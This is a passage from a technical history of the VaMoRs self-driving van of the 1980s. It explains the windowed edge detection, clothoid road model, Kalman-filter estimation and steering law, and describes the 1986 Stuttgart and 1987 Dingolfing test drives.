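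Many researchers favoured much faster computers with thousands of simple processors that all perform the same operation on different pixels. Dickmanns and Graefe objected that such a machine has to treat sky, hills and lane markings alike, and may use 90% or more of its power on parts of the picture already known to be useless. None of their own applications had needed more than about ten features, and even ten windows cover only about a quarter of the image.

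Windows also made it easy to divide the work among processors. Each processor could search one region with whatever method suited the feature there, with little need to wait for the others. Windows could change position, size and shape while the program ran, which kept a marking inside one window. With fixed regions, a marking would often have crossed from one processor's region into another's, and another program would have had to join the pieces.

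### How a processor found an edge

K. D. Kuhnert, another doctoral student at UniBwM, developed the edge search method and called it controlled correlation. Correlation means laying a small pattern, or mask, over the image, multiplying each element of the mask by the pixel beneath it, and adding the products. The sum is high where the image resembles the mask.

When the mask −1, −1, +1, +1 is applied to the pixel row 60, 62, 61, 180, 183, 182, the sum at the first position is −60 − 62 + 61 + 180 = 119. The sums at the next two positions are 240 and 124. The peak marks the edge, between 61 and 180. The masks contained only −1, 0 and +1, so the processor could skip the zeros and avoid multiplication, which was slow on an 8086. Kuhnert also removed loops from the program and had all memory addresses worked out in advance, so the search became one long list of additions and subtractions.

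A real mask extends over several rows. Adding pixels along the edge averages out noise such as dirt or a flickering signal, if the mask points in the same direction as the edge. Suppose a mask has seven rows, each with one −1 and one +1. If the edge is tilted by 30° from the mask, it has moved 1.7 pixels sideways by the outermost rows. Both elements in those rows then lie on the same side of the edge and cancel, so the peak shrinks.

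The road model predicts the direction of each edge as well as its position, so the search has to try only a few masks instead of masks for every direction. The version that Hock and Dickmanns describe had masks for 32 directions, about 6° apart, but needed to try only three of them per window. An 80286 processor could search two windows of 48 by 48 pixels this way in less than 40 ms.

The processor moved the mask only along a straight search path at right angles to the predicted edge, and accepted the first large peak or the best one. In Dickmanns and Graefe's example, the van follows the white line at the left side of a road. The processor searches five parallel paths, six pixels apart, and gets five points on the line. The mask has 14 nonzero elements, the region covers 2,016 pixels, and the whole search takes less than 33 ms on an 8086. A version with three paths took less than 16 ms.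 Two of the longer searches would fit into an 80 ms cycle, which agrees with Dickmanns' later remark that each processor managed only a few edge features per cycle.

In the example, the paint has worn away on the third path, and the search finds the border of the pavement instead. Kuhnert's more careful version would have rejected this point, but it was slower. Dickmanns and Graefe argued that a fast search with occasional errors could make the whole system better. Most errors disappear within a few images, and the road model can detect a point far from the other four. This argument is good for worn paint, where the errors are brief and isolated, but weaker for a long shadow or a seam parallel to the marking, which can cause errors on every path in image after image.

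In *Distributed Scene Analysis For Autonomous Road Vehicle Guidance* (1987), Mysliwetz and Dickmanns addressed this problem by relying more on the road model to select edges. In the version Hock and Dickmanns later described, each window returned up to four candidate edges instead of one. The program compared them with the predicted edge and either used the best fits or rejected them all. This kept a processor from discarding a faint lane marking in favour of a sharper shadow. The faster 80386 boards made road recognition much more robust in the shadows of trees, which suggests that the system had been weak there before.

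### What the windows could miss

The van could not detect anything outside the windows. If they covered only the lane markings, it would miss a box in the middle of the lane, even one that was clear in the camera's picture. Dickmanns and Graefe acknowledged that new objects were often difficult to discover, because the program might have no information about what they looked like or where they would first appear, and had little time to get it. Additional windows could search the road ahead, but they also needed processors, so the saving in computing was greatest on an empty road.

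Starting was easier because the van stood still and time did not matter. The program could assume that the van was on a road and roughly parallel to it, so it had to search only limited areas for the road's edges.

While the van was moving, the positions of the windows also depended on the prediction, but a small error in it did no harm. In the example with a focal length of 500 pixels, an edge can move 16 pixels from the centre of a window before leaving it, which corresponds to a turn of 1.8°. To turn that far within 80 ms at 96 km/h, the van would need a sideways acceleration greater than gravity, which its tyres could not deliver. *Custom-designed microprocessor systems BVVx* instead describes the simpler rule from the pole cart, which centred each window where its edge had last appeared. On a motorway, the two rules would have given nearly the same result.

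Errors that lasted for several cycles were more dangerous. Under a bridge, for example, the camera's automatic iris could take too long to adjust to the darkness, and the edges vanished. They usually reappeared close to where they had been. If they did not, or if a window had locked on to the wrong edge, the higher-level program had to move the windows back using only the image data inside them. A wrong estimate of the road could place all the windows on edges that happened to fit it, and the program would miss the correct markings a few pixels outside. Checking that the edges in several windows belonged to one plausible road made this less likely but could not rule it out.

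### Who did what

Dickmanns' institute for system dynamics and flight mechanics equipped the van, and Graefe's institute for measurement technology built its image processors. Credit for the windows is less clear. Dickmanns wrote in 2015 that he had designed the window approach and Graefe had implemented it. Graefe's sole-authored 1984 paper presents freely movable windows as a feature of the two processors. In the preface to their joint papers of 1988, Dickmanns and Graefe attribute the whole approach to ten years of work at both institutes. Dickmanns' account is plausible, since prediction came from his side and the hardware from Graefe's, but his own statement is the only source for it.

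Accounts of the edge search differ slightly as well. *Visual perception*, on Dickmanns' website, credits Kuhnert with the idea and Birger Mysliwetz with turning it into very efficient real-time code. Hock and Dickmanns, writing closer to the time, credit Kuhnert with a very efficient program in 1985, and the timings on the 8086 support them. Mysliwetz probably improved how the search worked with the road model, the subject of his thesis. He had also worked on controlling the cameras' viewing direction since 1984.

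Alfred Zapp was responsible for the driving itself. He used two cooperating estimators, one for the curvature of the road ahead and one for the van's position and motion relative to the road, and calculated the steering and speed commands from their results (Zapp 1988, *Automatische Straßenfahrzeugführung durch Rechnersehen*).

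## How VaMoRs estimated the road and steered

The image processors in VaMoRs delivered a few edge positions every 80 ms. To calculate a steering angle from them, the program needed a description of the road that a few edges could determine, equations for the van's motion along it, and a formula for where each edge should appear in the image. Dickmanns and Zapp (1987) combined the three for motorways with good lane markings in *A Curvature-based Scheme for Improving Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision*. When they presented the paper in 1986, they had shown the complete loop only in the simulator, but had also tested the image processing on a typical autobahn scene at speeds up to 100 km/h.

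### The road as two numbers

The curvature of a road is the angle by which it turns per metre, or one divided by its radius. A bend with a 500 m radius has a curvature of 0.002 per metre. Along a clothoid, the curvature changes at a steady rate:

*C(l) = C0 + C1 · l*

Here *l* is the distance along the road, *C0* is the curvature at the van and *C1* is the change in curvature per metre. On a straight road both *C0* and *C1* are zero, and on a circular arc only *C1* is zero. If a road takes 100 m to pass from a straight into a bend with a 500 m radius, *C1* is 0.00002 per square metre.

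Adding up the curvature gives the road's change of direction, *C0 L + C1 L²/2* after a distance *L*. Adding up the direction gives the sideways displacement:

*y_C = C0 L²/2 + C1 L³/6*

In the 500 m bend, the road 30 m ahead lies 0.002 × 900 / 2 = 0.9 m to the side. The formula assumes that the road turns only slightly within the look-ahead distance. Here it turns by 3.4°, so the result is correct to within a millimetre.

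Drawing such a curve on a map requires five numbers: two for the starting point, one for the starting direction, and the two curvature parameters. Dickmanns argues that a driver who just wants to stay in lane, without larger navigation goals, needs only the local curvature and the position on the road, so the program could ignore absolute coordinates. He counts this change of description among the main results of the group's publicly funded projects in the 1980s.

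Road engineers use clothoids because the smooth change in curvature spares passengers a sudden jerk at the start of a bend, as Cudrano, Gallazzi and colleagues explain. A vehicle at constant speed follows a clothoid when its steering angle changes at a constant rate, so the same curve suits both the road and the van's path along it.

A real road consists of many clothoid pieces, and *C1* jumps at each joint. Dickmanns' example, for a design speed of 70 km/h, has bends with radii between 200 and 700 m. Without a map, the program could not predict where the next joint would come, so it had to treat each jump as a random disturbance and adjust after detecting it.

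### From geometry to motion

A road does not change with time, but the stretch in front of a moving van does. If the van covers *V* metres per second and the curvature changes by *C1* per metre, the curvature at the van changes by *V · C1* per second. With *y* for the van's offset from the centre of the lane, *ψ* for its heading relative to the road, *λ* for the steering angle and *a* for the wheelbase, a simplified model of the drive is

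- *dC0/dt = V · C1*
- *dy/dt = V · ψ*
- *dψ/dt = V (λ/a − C0)*

where everything to the left counts as positive. In the second line, a van that points 1° away from the road's direction at 96 km/h (26.7 m/s) drifts sideways by 0.47 m every second. In the third, the heading stays constant if the van turns exactly as fast as the road does, which requires *λ = a · C0*. VaMoRs had a wheelbase of 3.5 m, so the 500 m bend called for a steering angle of only 0.4°.

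*C0* now follows a differential equation in time, as the pole's angle did in the laboratory, so the same predict-and-correct cycle could estimate it. *Road recognition and vehicle guidance*, a page on Dickmanns' website, names this step and recursive estimation as the keys to the group's success.

The version that Dickmanns published in 1992 adds two refinements. One concerns the tyres. A tyre produces a sideways force only if it rolls at a slight angle to the direction in which it points. In a bend, the whole vehicle therefore points a little away from the direction in which it travels. The difference is the slip angle *β*, counted here as positive when the van points further into the bend. It follows the equation

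*dβ/dt = (V/a − p) λ − 2 p β*, with *p = k / (m V)*

and the sideways speed becomes *V (ψ − β)*. The constants for VaMoRs were a mass *m* of 4,000 kg and a tyre coefficient *k* of 150 kN per radian.

With these values, a model that ignored slip would have been adequate for slow driving on the university campus but noticeably wrong on the autobahn. In the 500 m bend at 96 km/h, the lateral acceleration is *V² · C0*, or 1.4 m/s², and the slip angle settles at about 0.9°, more than twice the steering angle. At 36 km/h the slip angle would be less than 0.1°. Slip also takes longer to build up at the higher speed, with a time constant of 0.36 s instead of 0.13 s.

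The other refinement handles the joints between clothoid pieces. When a joint lies within the look-ahead distance, no single value of *C1* fits the whole visible stretch. The 1992 model therefore uses an average value, which describes the visible stretch as one smooth curve, and a separate value for the piece of road itself. The average approaches the separate value at the rate *3V/L*, so it closes about 63% of the gap each time the van travels a third of the look-ahead distance.

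### Where a lane edge appears in the image

Suppose the lane has width *b* and the camera points along the van's axis from a height *h*. On a flat road, an image row that lies *r* pixels below the horizon shows the ground at the distance *L = f h / r*, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. At that distance, the edge of the lane lies half a lane width from the centre line. The centre line in turn has moved sideways by *y_C* because of the bend. Seen from the van, both shift the other way by the van's own offset *y* and by *ψ L* because of its heading. Perspective multiplies the total by *f / L*:

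*x = f · ( ± b/(2L) + C0 L/2 + C1 L²/6 − ψ − y/L )*

The plus sign applies to the left edge and the minus sign to the right one. The published equation has two more terms, one for the camera's pan angle and one for the distance between the camera and the van's centre of gravity.

Each unknown affects the picture differently. With the focal length of 500 pixels used earlier, a lane edge moves by the following number of pixels, with shifts to the left counted as positive:

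| Change | 10 m ahead | 30 m ahead | 60 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van 10 cm further left | −5.0 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
| Van turned 1° further left | −8.7 | −8.7 | −8.7 |
| *C0* higher by 0.002 per m | +5.0 | +15.0 | +30.0 |
| *C1* higher by 0.00002 per m² | +0.2 | +1.5 | +6.0 |

An offset shifts the lane edges in the image mainly near the van, a change of heading shifts them equally in all rows, and curvature shifts them most far away. The program could separate these causes only by measuring edges at several distances, so it spread its windows over different rows. By 1992 it used four windows on each side of the lane.

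The last line of the table shows that changing *C1* hardly moves the edges within 30 m. Raising *C0* by 0.0002 per metre would also move an edge 30 m away by 1.5 pixels, and at 10 m the effects of the two changes differ by only a third of a pixel. *Stable Road Lane Model Based on Clothoids*, by Gackstatter, Thomas and colleagues, notes, citing a 2003 paper by D. Swartz, that different curvature parameters can produce curves of similar shape. The filter could therefore learn little about *C1* from a single picture. It had to infer *C1* from how *C0* changed over many pictures as the van drove on.

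### Correcting every state from one edge

A basic Kalman filter requires measurements to depend linearly on the state, so that doubling a change in the state doubles the shift in the measurement. The equation above meets this condition for a fixed image row on a flat road, but not when the distance *L* depends on something unknown, such as a hill or the tilt of the camera.

The extended Kalman filter gets around this by using the full nonlinear equation to predict and only its slope at the predicted state to correct. The slope is a table of sensitivities like the one above, called a Jacobian matrix. The docking platform had already used a table of this kind. Hock and Dickmanns stress that the program never has to solve the perspective equation backwards.

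The following example uses invented uncertainties to show how the correction works. Before the next picture, the prediction is typically wrong by 10 cm in offset, 0.5° in heading and 0.0005 per metre in *C0*. For an edge 30 m away, these errors correspond to 1.7, 4.4 and 3.8 pixels, and the measurement is typically wrong by 1 pixel. The squares of these four pixel errors add up to 36.9, so the prediction and the measurement should typically differ by the square root of 36.9, or about 6 pixels.

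Now the processor finds the edge 4 pixels further left than predicted. The filter cannot tell which of the three quantities is wrong, so it changes all of them, and most of all those that could best explain the error:

- it moves the van 2 cm to the right,
- turns it 0.24° to the right,
- and raises *C0* by 0.0002 per metre.

Together, these changes account for 3.9 of the 4 pixels. The next edge, 10 m away, helps to separate the causes. If only the curvature was wrong, this edge should be 1.3 pixels from its original prediction, but the corrected state predicts a shift of 3.5 pixels. Processing this edge makes the filter reverse the change in offset and raise the correction of *C0* to 0.0003 per metre. Further edges and pictures bring the estimate closer to the truth.

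Dickmanns said that such an update "may look like magic" to people used to inverting the perspective directly. The information comes from the equations of motion and the uncertainties, so its accuracy is limited by theirs.

The program also used these uncertainties to reject bad edges. In the 1992 version, it ignored a window for one cycle if the edge found there lay more than three standard deviations from the prediction. With the numbers above, that would be about 18 pixels. Once the filter has settled and the prediction is accurate to one pixel, the limit shrinks to about 4 pixels. This rule excludes most shadows, but it also rejects correct edges if the filter underestimates its uncertainty.

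### Why the pictures had to come quickly

Replacing a curve by its slope works only for small changes. For example, if the van's nose rises by 0.1°, the image row that showed the road 30 m ahead now shows it at 30.8 m, and the slope predicts this to within 2 cm. If the nose rises by 1°, the row shows the road at 40.6 m, but the slope predicts 37.9 m. Making the change ten times as large makes the error over a hundred times as large.

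A high image rate keeps the changes between successive images small. When VaMoRs entered a 500 m bend at 96 km/h through a 100 m transition, the curvature *C0* grew by 0.00004 per metre in 80 ms. This moved the edge at 30 m by a third of a pixel.

Linearisation was another reason for the group's rule of about ten pictures a second. Dickmanns calls a high rate mandatory for keeping the linearisation error small, and he judged the approximation good enough at 12.5 to 25 pictures a second. A high rate does not reduce the error at the start, because that error depends on the first guess and not on how far the van has moved.

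### The steering law

The simplest way to steer by camera uses no road model. A controller tracks the road's edge in one or more image rows and turns the steering wheel in proportion to the edge's distance from a fixed position in the image. According to Hock and Dickmanns, this works well in simple situations if one chooses the gain properly and probably adjusts it to the speed. But in a long bend the wheels must stay turned, and this controller turns them only while the edge is away from its fixed position.

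VaMoRs instead used the estimated state. Its steering law had a curvature term, which supplied the angle that the bend requires, and feedback to remove any remaining error:

*λ = a C0 − k_y · y − k_ψ · (ψ − β)*

This form, with *β* included, matches the 1992 state vector. If the gains are set so that the van corrects about 90% of an offset within four seconds without overshooting the centre, the wheels turn 0.28° per metre of offset at 96 km/h and 2° per metre at 36 km/h. The angle is larger at low speed because a slower van must steer more to move sideways the same distance in the same time.

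Without the curvature term, a calculation with these gains puts the van 1.4 m outside the centre of the lane in the 500 m bend, because only an offset can then keep the wheels at the required 0.4°. If the van is 2 m wide and the lane is 3.75 m wide, it has less than 0.9 m to spare on each side when centred, so it would drive over the marking. Dickmanns and Zapp reported that their earlier method had such steady errors in bends and that estimating the curvature explicitly eliminated them. A 10% error in the estimate of *C0* still leaves an offset of about 14 cm.

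Ignoring slip would be nearly as harmful. At 96 km/h, the van has to point 0.9° into the bend, so a controller that tried to bring *ψ* to zero would leave the van 0.8 m from the centre. The group also fed back an integral of the lateral offset, a sum that grows for as long as an offset lasts. This slowly corrects for effects left out of the model, such as a side wind or a small error in the steering angle sensor.

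In the 1992 model, the computer commanded how fast the steering angle changed, and the angle itself was part of the state. On a clothoid at constant speed, this rate is constant, and for the transition in the example it is about 0.1° per second.

### Choosing the speed

Lateral acceleration grows with the square of the speed, so a limit on it gives a maximum speed for any curvature:

*V_max = √(a_max / C)*

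In the group's 1986 demonstration on a test area, lateral acceleration was limited to 1 m/s², which slowed the van to about 7 m/s on a circle with a radius of roughly 50 m. At that limit, VaMoRs could take a 500 m bend at about 80 km/h and needed a radius of at least 710 m to hold 96 km/h. By 1991 a typical limit was 0.2 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 2 m/s², which a driver would still find comfortable. This raised the maximum speed in the 500 m bend to 113 km/h.

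The program could slow down before a bend because *C0 + C1 · L* gives the curvature at the far end of the visible stretch. But with a look-ahead distance of 30 m, it had little time to brake. Slowing from 96 to 80 km/h within that distance requires fairly hard braking, at about 3.5 m/s². A clothoid eases the problem because the permitted speed falls gradually along it.

### Hills

The model so far assumes a flat road, so a slight vertical curve causes a small error in distance at short range but a large one at long range. Suppose the camera is 2 m above the road, which curves upwards with a radius of 5 km, as at the bottom of a shallow dip. At 30 m the road has risen by only 9 cm, and the flat-road formula gives a distance of 31.4 m. At 100 m it has risen by 1 m and appears 5 rows below the horizon instead of 10, so the formula gives 200 m.

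Dickmanns and Mysliwetz (1992), in *Recursive 3-D road and relative ego-state recognition*, added vertical curvature to the model, using two more numbers of the same kind as the horizontal pair but separate from them. One can then superimpose the two curves, as long as the road is not too steep. *Perception of horizontal and vertical curvature*, another page on the website, gives the limit as a slope of about 15°, or 26%, which roads very rarely exceed.

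The picture contains the necessary information if both edges of the lane are visible. In each row of the picture, the midpoint between the edges shows how far the road has moved sideways. The spacing between the edges shows how far away that part of the road is, because a lane of known width looks narrower with distance. Comparing this distance with the row's height in the picture shows whether the road rises or falls.

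The filter estimated nine quantities 25 times a second, twice the rate of the 1987 system, on four Intel 80286 processors and one 80386. They are probably the nine that Dickmanns lists in his other paper of that year:

- for the van, the steering angle, slip angle, offset and heading,
- for the horizontal course of the road, the curvature and the two values of its rate of change,
- for the vertical course, the curvature and its rate of change.

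Dickmanns and Mysliwetz tested the method with VaMoRs on a hilly country road, but how accurately it measured the hills is less clear. The simulator provided the true state for easy comparison with the estimate, but Dickmanns noted that such reference data are usually very expensive to collect on a real road. In a later test, Reinhold Behringer's program viewed an autobahn underpass near Neubiberg. The website describes the estimated vertical curvature as "qualitatively correct" but of unknown accuracy, because small variations in lane width disturb the result.

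In a single row of the picture, a 4 m wide lane 60 m ahead on a flat road looks the same as a lane of the assumed 3.75 m width 56 m ahead on a road that has risen by 12.5 cm. No filter can distinguish the two from that row alone. A steady change over many rows or pictures makes them easier to distinguish.

### When the road is not flat or the width changes

The nine quantities include neither the lane width nor the van's pitch angle. If the van's nose dips by 1° under braking, the image row that should show the road 30 m ahead shows it 24 m ahead, and the lane looks a quarter wider than expected.

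While both edges are visible, this has little effect on the steering, because both move outwards by the same amount and their midpoint still shows which way the van has to steer. If only one edge is visible, the program has to calculate the centre of the lane from that edge and the assumed lane width. In the example, its estimate of the van's offset would be wrong by about half a metre, and the van would steer towards the visible edge. Assuming the wrong lane width causes a smaller error of the same kind. If the lane is 20 cm wider than assumed, the error is 10 cm.

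The group later relaxed both assumptions. The system in Dickmanns' *An All-Transputer Visual Autobahn-Autopilot/copilot* also estimated the lane width and the number of lanes. *Road recognition and vehicle guidance* lists a 1994 paper by Behringer and Hötzl on estimating the pitch angle and the lane width together. In *EMS-Vision*, Lützeler and Dickmanns later let the lane width change linearly along the road. Each extra unknown makes the model more flexible, but the system must then estimate more values from the same few edges.

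### When the edges disappear

Dickmanns shows a winter scene in which a low sun casts the shadows of bare branches across the road. In such pictures, the program might reject the edges from more than half of its eight windows, but the van still drove at up to 30 km/h. He thought a longer look-ahead distance and a wider range of edge detectors would probably help.

If all edges disappear, the van can steer only by its prediction. Suppose the last estimate was wrong by 0.2° in heading and 0.0002 per metre in curvature. At 96 km/h, the van would be about 0.2 m off after one second, almost half a metre after two, and 0.9 m after three, which is all the room it has in the lane. It could therefore cross the shadow of a bridge, but not a long stretch without markings. The uncertainty also grows faster and faster. When the van's later software could no longer detect a crossroad at close range, Lützeler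 and Dickmanns saw the variance of the estimated distance to it rise with the cube of time.

Gackstatter and colleagues, a group from Audi and two German universities, also wrote that the Dickmanns and Mysliwetz model has problems when edge detection fails in complex situations. They added a sensor for the car's rate of turn and a digital map. In one test at about 50 km/h, they made their program ignore all lane markings for ten seconds, after which its estimated position was less than 1 m off. With a poor map, however, the program reported lane changes that had never happened. VaMoRs had no such map, so it could recover only by finding the markings again.

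### When the starting guess is wrong

The filter improves an existing estimate, so it needs an initial guess. A bad guess puts the windows in the wrong place. It also means the slopes in the Jacobian matrix are calculated for the wrong state, so the corrections may point in the wrong direction.

In the winter scene, the shadow of a tree trunk can make a long, straight edge that looks like the border of a road. A program that judged each edge separately could start from that shadow. The group's program looked for a pair of lines that converge in the distance and enclose a large area near the van, and no other edge formed such a pair with the shadow.

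The system chose a first guess and tried to track it. If the prediction errors shrank below certain limits, it accepted the guess; otherwise, it tried another. Dickmanns reported that this worked in surprisingly many cases but left many problems unsolved, especially when one object hid part of another.

### When the road does not follow the rules

*C0 + C1 · l* is a first approximation to any curvature that changes smoothly, and over 30 m this is usually enough. The method therefore does not require roads to be built from clothoids, and the group found clothoids suitable for minor roads designed without them.

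The formula is less accurate in tight bends, where the turn is no longer small. With a radius of 50 m, the road 30 m ahead lies 10 m to the side, but the formula gives 9 m. The two edges of the lane also need different curves. Gackstatter and colleagues point out that two clothoids with changing curvature can never be exactly parallel. In the 500 m bend, using the centre line's curvature for both edges causes an error of about 3 mm at 30 m, far too little to see in the picture. In the 50 m bend, the error is about 35 cm for the inner edge. A van that has slowed down for the bend can use a shorter look-ahead distance, which reduces both errors.

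The assumption of a single continuous road fails at a junction. Lützeler and Dickmanns had to shorten the look-ahead distance there, since the road ends at a T-junction. They also monitored two warning signs, the share of expected edges that the program found and the average distance between the predicted and measured edges. If that distance stays large, the model is probably wrong or the program has matched the wrong edges. In 1988, Dickmanns and Graefe still changed the model offline in such cases, after a run.

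As early as December 1986, the van had to follow a line that did not fit the clothoid model of a road. The line painted on the test area for a demonstration was supposed to spiral smoothly into a circle, but it met the circle at a slight kink, where its direction changed abruptly. A clothoid's direction always changes gradually. According to *Skidpan demo to Daimler-Benz AG in 1986*, the group left the line as it was to test how well the vision system could handle it. The van got past the kink and then circled the area at about 7 m/s.

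## The first drives in 1986 and 1987

VaMoRs first drove itself in the autumn of 1986 on the university's campus in Neubiberg. The campus lay on a disused airfield, whose taxiways gave the group room to test the van away from public roads. Alfred Zapp led the work to get the whole system running and measure how the van responded to its controls. In *Fahrzeuge lernen sehen*, Dickmanns (2001) dates the order for the van to 1985 and the end of its conversion to 1986, about a year later than he does elsewhere, but his accounts agree that the first autonomous drives took place in 1986.

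### A demonstration for Daimler-Benz

After the group published its first results on the pole and the docking platform, managers from Daimler-Benz asked whether UniBwM would join them in a project on road vehicles. The federal research ministry had announced funding for joint projects between industry and universities that year. According to Dickmanns, the company's director of research would approve the plan only if the group demonstrated in December 1986 that the van could control its steering and speed using its cameras. A member of the company's board, possibly the research director himself, watched the demonstration.

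Dickmanns dates the start of the joint project to 1986. But if its approval depended on a demonstration in December, little joint work can have taken place before 1987, and the timeline on Dyna-Vision gives 1987/88 as the start. A later start fits *Entwicklung des Gesichtssinns für automatisiertes Fahren* (Dickmanns, 2017), which states that the university carried out the 1986 and 1987 drives on its own initiative.

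The demonstration took place on the company's skidpan in Stuttgart, a large paved area for testing how vehicles behave when they slide. A white line ran along the access road, continued into the skidpan as a narrowing spiral and ended at a circle. The circle was the unpainted border between dark basalt paving on the inside and lighter concrete on the outside.

The van started close to the line and roughly parallel to it. When the safety driver signalled, it accelerated on its own to 10 m/s (36 km/h) and followed the line at a set distance. It had only this one line to measure, instead of the two edges of a motorway lane, but one line is enough on flat ground.

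As the line curved more tightly, the van had to slow down to keep its lateral acceleration within 1 m/s². At 10 m/s, it would reach that limit at a radius of 100 m, so it could take the first part of the spiral at full speed. It then slowed to about 7 m/s for the circle. These figures imply that the circle had a radius of about 49 m and required a steering angle of about 4°, ten times the angle for a 500 m bend. The van stayed on course at the slight kink where the painted spiral met the circle, and also where the painted line changed to a border between two surfaces. The edge search needed only a jump in brightness, which both the line and the border provided.

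One lap was about 310 m and took 44 seconds, during which the system evaluated some 550 images. The van kept circling until the driver ended the run. Dickmanns points out that this steady circling made it easy to check how well the system recognised the curve. On a circle the correct steering angle and speed are constant, so any wavering would have been visible from outside.

Dickmanns' accounts differ on the acceleration limit. The 2001 book gives 0.2 g (about 2 m/s²), twice the figure in his later review. At the higher limit, a speed of 7 m/s would imply a turning radius of only 25 m, and the van could have driven a circle of 49 m radius at almost its full 10 m/s. The lower figure is more likely, because Dickmanns gives it together with the speed of 7 m/s. The group typically used 0.2 g by 1991, and he may have applied that value to 1986.

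The sources also differ on speed control. In the timeline, vision controlled only the steering and lateral acceleration controlled the speed, while Dickmanns writes that vision guided both. The two descriptions are compatible if the camera supplied the curvature and the acceleration limit was used to convert it into a speed, as Zapp describes in his thesis.

Controlling speed and steering together was harder than steering alone. Volkswagen had a van with a camera system called Optopilot. According to Dickmanns, a competitor, it evaluated only a few rows of the image and steered at a fixed speed of up to 50 km/h. At 50 km/h on the circle in Stuttgart, the lateral acceleration would have been nearly 4 m/s², four times the limit for VaMoRs. The spiral tested whether VaMoRs could recognise that the curve was tightening and slow down in time, without a map or a command from the driver.

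### The van follows its own shadow

Dickmanns also describes a failure, apparently on the same circle. Late on a winter afternoon, the sun was low and the van cast a long shadow. As the van drove along the border between the two surfaces, the edge of its shadow lined up exactly with that border. The van suddenly left the curve and drove straight ahead, following its own shadow. The safety driver, taken by surprise, switched the system off. The group understood what had happened only after analysing the run.

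At the time, the program always chose the edge with the sharpest change in brightness, and the shadow's edge was sharper than the border between basalt and concrete. The prediction could not prevent the mistake, because at the moment of contact the shadow's edge lay where the program expected the border and ran in the same direction.

The error also would not have corrected itself. A tree's shadow stays on the ground, so it moves through the image as the van drives past, and the program can use several images to detect that it does not fit. But the van's own shadow moves with the van, so as long as the van drives straight ahead, the shadow's edge stays in the same place in every image, like the edge of a perfectly straight road. A program that set the van's speed based on the road's curvature might even have accelerated.

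A van that drives straight ahead at 7 m/s on a circle of 49 m radius is half a metre off course after one second and two metres off after two. This did no harm on an open skidpan, but on a road the driver would have had very little time to react. The group later compared several candidate edges with the prediction, which reduced the risk of following a sharp shadow. This would not have removed the risk here, because both edges briefly fitted equally well.

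### An unfinished bridge near Dingolfing

A taxiway and a skidpan are too small for driving at motorway speed. The director of the Autobahndirektion Süd, the authority in Munich responsible for motorways in southern Bavaria, had heard of the project and offered the group a new stretch of autobahn near Dingolfing, north-east of Munich, as a test track. More than 20 km of road surface were finished, but the stretch had no connection to the public network because work on a bridge was behind schedule.

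Dickmanns (2024), in *Evolution of the “4-D Approach” to Dynamic Vision for Vehicles*, places the stretch on the A94, almost certainly a slip made 37 years after the event. Dingolfing lies on the A92, which runs from Munich to Deggendorf, while the A94 passes well to the south. A preview of motorway construction in 1987 in the magazine archive Zwischengas also lists the A92 among the southern German motorways due to be extended that year.

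Some of the road's lane markings were still missing. Dickmanns does not specify which ones, or how the program worked without them. It may have used the edge of the pavement instead, as it did in the example of the worn line. A gap could also have been short enough to cross on the prediction alone, since at 96 km/h the vehicle would cover 50 m in less than two seconds.

Zapp and his coworkers raised the speed in steps through the spring and summer of 1987. This was sensible because the system could measure each slice of road only about 11 times at 96 km/h, down from 30 times at the 36 km/h of the Stuttgart demonstration. An uncorrected heading error also carried the van sideways almost three times as fast at the higher speed.

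In August the van reached 96 km/h, the most its engine could deliver, so the group never found the speed at which its vision system would have failed on an empty motorway. In 1986 it had tested the image processing alone on an autobahn scene at up to 100 km/h. The August drive showed that the complete loop worked at nearly that speed in a real van, even though the equations described its steering, tyres and suspension only approximately.

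The van covered distances of more than 20 km without human control. Dickmanns and Graefe reported in 1988 that it had driven the whole stretch several times in various weather conditions, and the timeline lists a video of autonomous driving in rain under 1987. At the van's top speed of 96 km/h, a 20 km drive would have taken twelve and a half minutes, or more than 9,000 cycles of prediction and correction. None of these accounts states that the van held that speed for the full distance.

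### What was automatic and what was missing

At Dingolfing the computer controlled the steering, throttle and brakes. Zapp's program also adapted the speed to the curvature of the road, as in Stuttgart, but it probably seldom needed to on this road. Even with the stricter limit of 1 m/s², the van would have had to slow down from its top speed only for bends with a radius below about 710 m, and bends on high-speed motorways are usually wider. The autobahn trial therefore tested stable steering at high speed, while the skidpan trial tested how speed and steering worked together in a tight curve at low speed.

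A safety driver sat in the van in Stuttgart, and Hock and Dickmanns describe operators and supervisors as part of its normal use outdoors. The accounts of the Dingolfing runs do not name the crew, but it presumably included a safety driver too.

The road had no traffic. A 1992 paper in the proceedings *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)* describes it as an "empty Autobahn", and *Road recognition and vehicle guidance* calls it an "obstacle-free stretch". The van did not have to choose an exit, detect other vehicles, keep its distance from them or let them merge. Zapp's thesis also covers changing lanes and stopping in front of an obstacle or driving round it, but the reports on Dingolfing mention none of these manoeuvres.

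Dickmanns argues that on a road without obstacles, safe driving requires knowing only the road's curvature and the vehicle's own lateral position. That is correct, but the condition is strong. At top speed the van's stopping distance was more than twice its look-ahead distance, so it could not have stopped for a box in the lane even if the program had recognised it. Driving this fast therefore required a closed road.

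Popular accounts often leave this out or confuse the van with later vehicles:

- Claytex's *When driverless cars rode across Europe… in the 80s* has VaMoRs riding the German autobahn at 96 km/h, without mentioning that the road was closed. In fact the group received permission for autonomous driving in public traffic only in 1992, and then with at least three people on board, according to Dyna-Vision's *First's in real-time vision with the test vehicle VaMoRs*.
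- WIRED's *A Brief History of Autonomous Vehicle Technology* describes the vehicle of 1987 as a sedan with 60 processing modules that detected objects in front and behind. This fits VaMP, the sedan of 1994. The van had about a dozen processors in its vision system.
- ABC7 News' *Meet the early pioneers who shaped the future of today's self-driving cars* dates the high-speed driving to 1986, when the van reached only 36 km/h in the demonstration.
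- Gizmodo Australia quotes a Politico article that places the tests of 1986 on the university's premises. This is right for the drives in the autumn, but the demonstration in December took place in Stuttgart.

The journalist Nedelea, in *The Self-Driving Car Story Started Earlier Than You Think*, correctly reports that VaMoRs drove on an unopened stretch of autobahn and controlled its own steering, throttle and brakes.

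### How well the van kept its lane

The group published the van's speed prominently, but how accurately it drove is much harder to establish. Dickmanns and Zapp described the system at a 1987 congress on automatic control in Munich, in *Autonomous High Speed Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision* (1988). According to the paper's summary, image processors tracked the markings at the edges of the road, and the system could guide a vehicle on well-structured roads at high speed. The summary gives no speeds, lane deviations or driver interventions. Dickmanns and Zapp probably wrote the paper before the van reached its top speed in August. The summary of the 1988 article by Dickmanns and Graefe includes the top speed, the distance and the weather, but no figures for errors. Dickmanns' accounts of 2001 and 2015 don't give any for these runs either.

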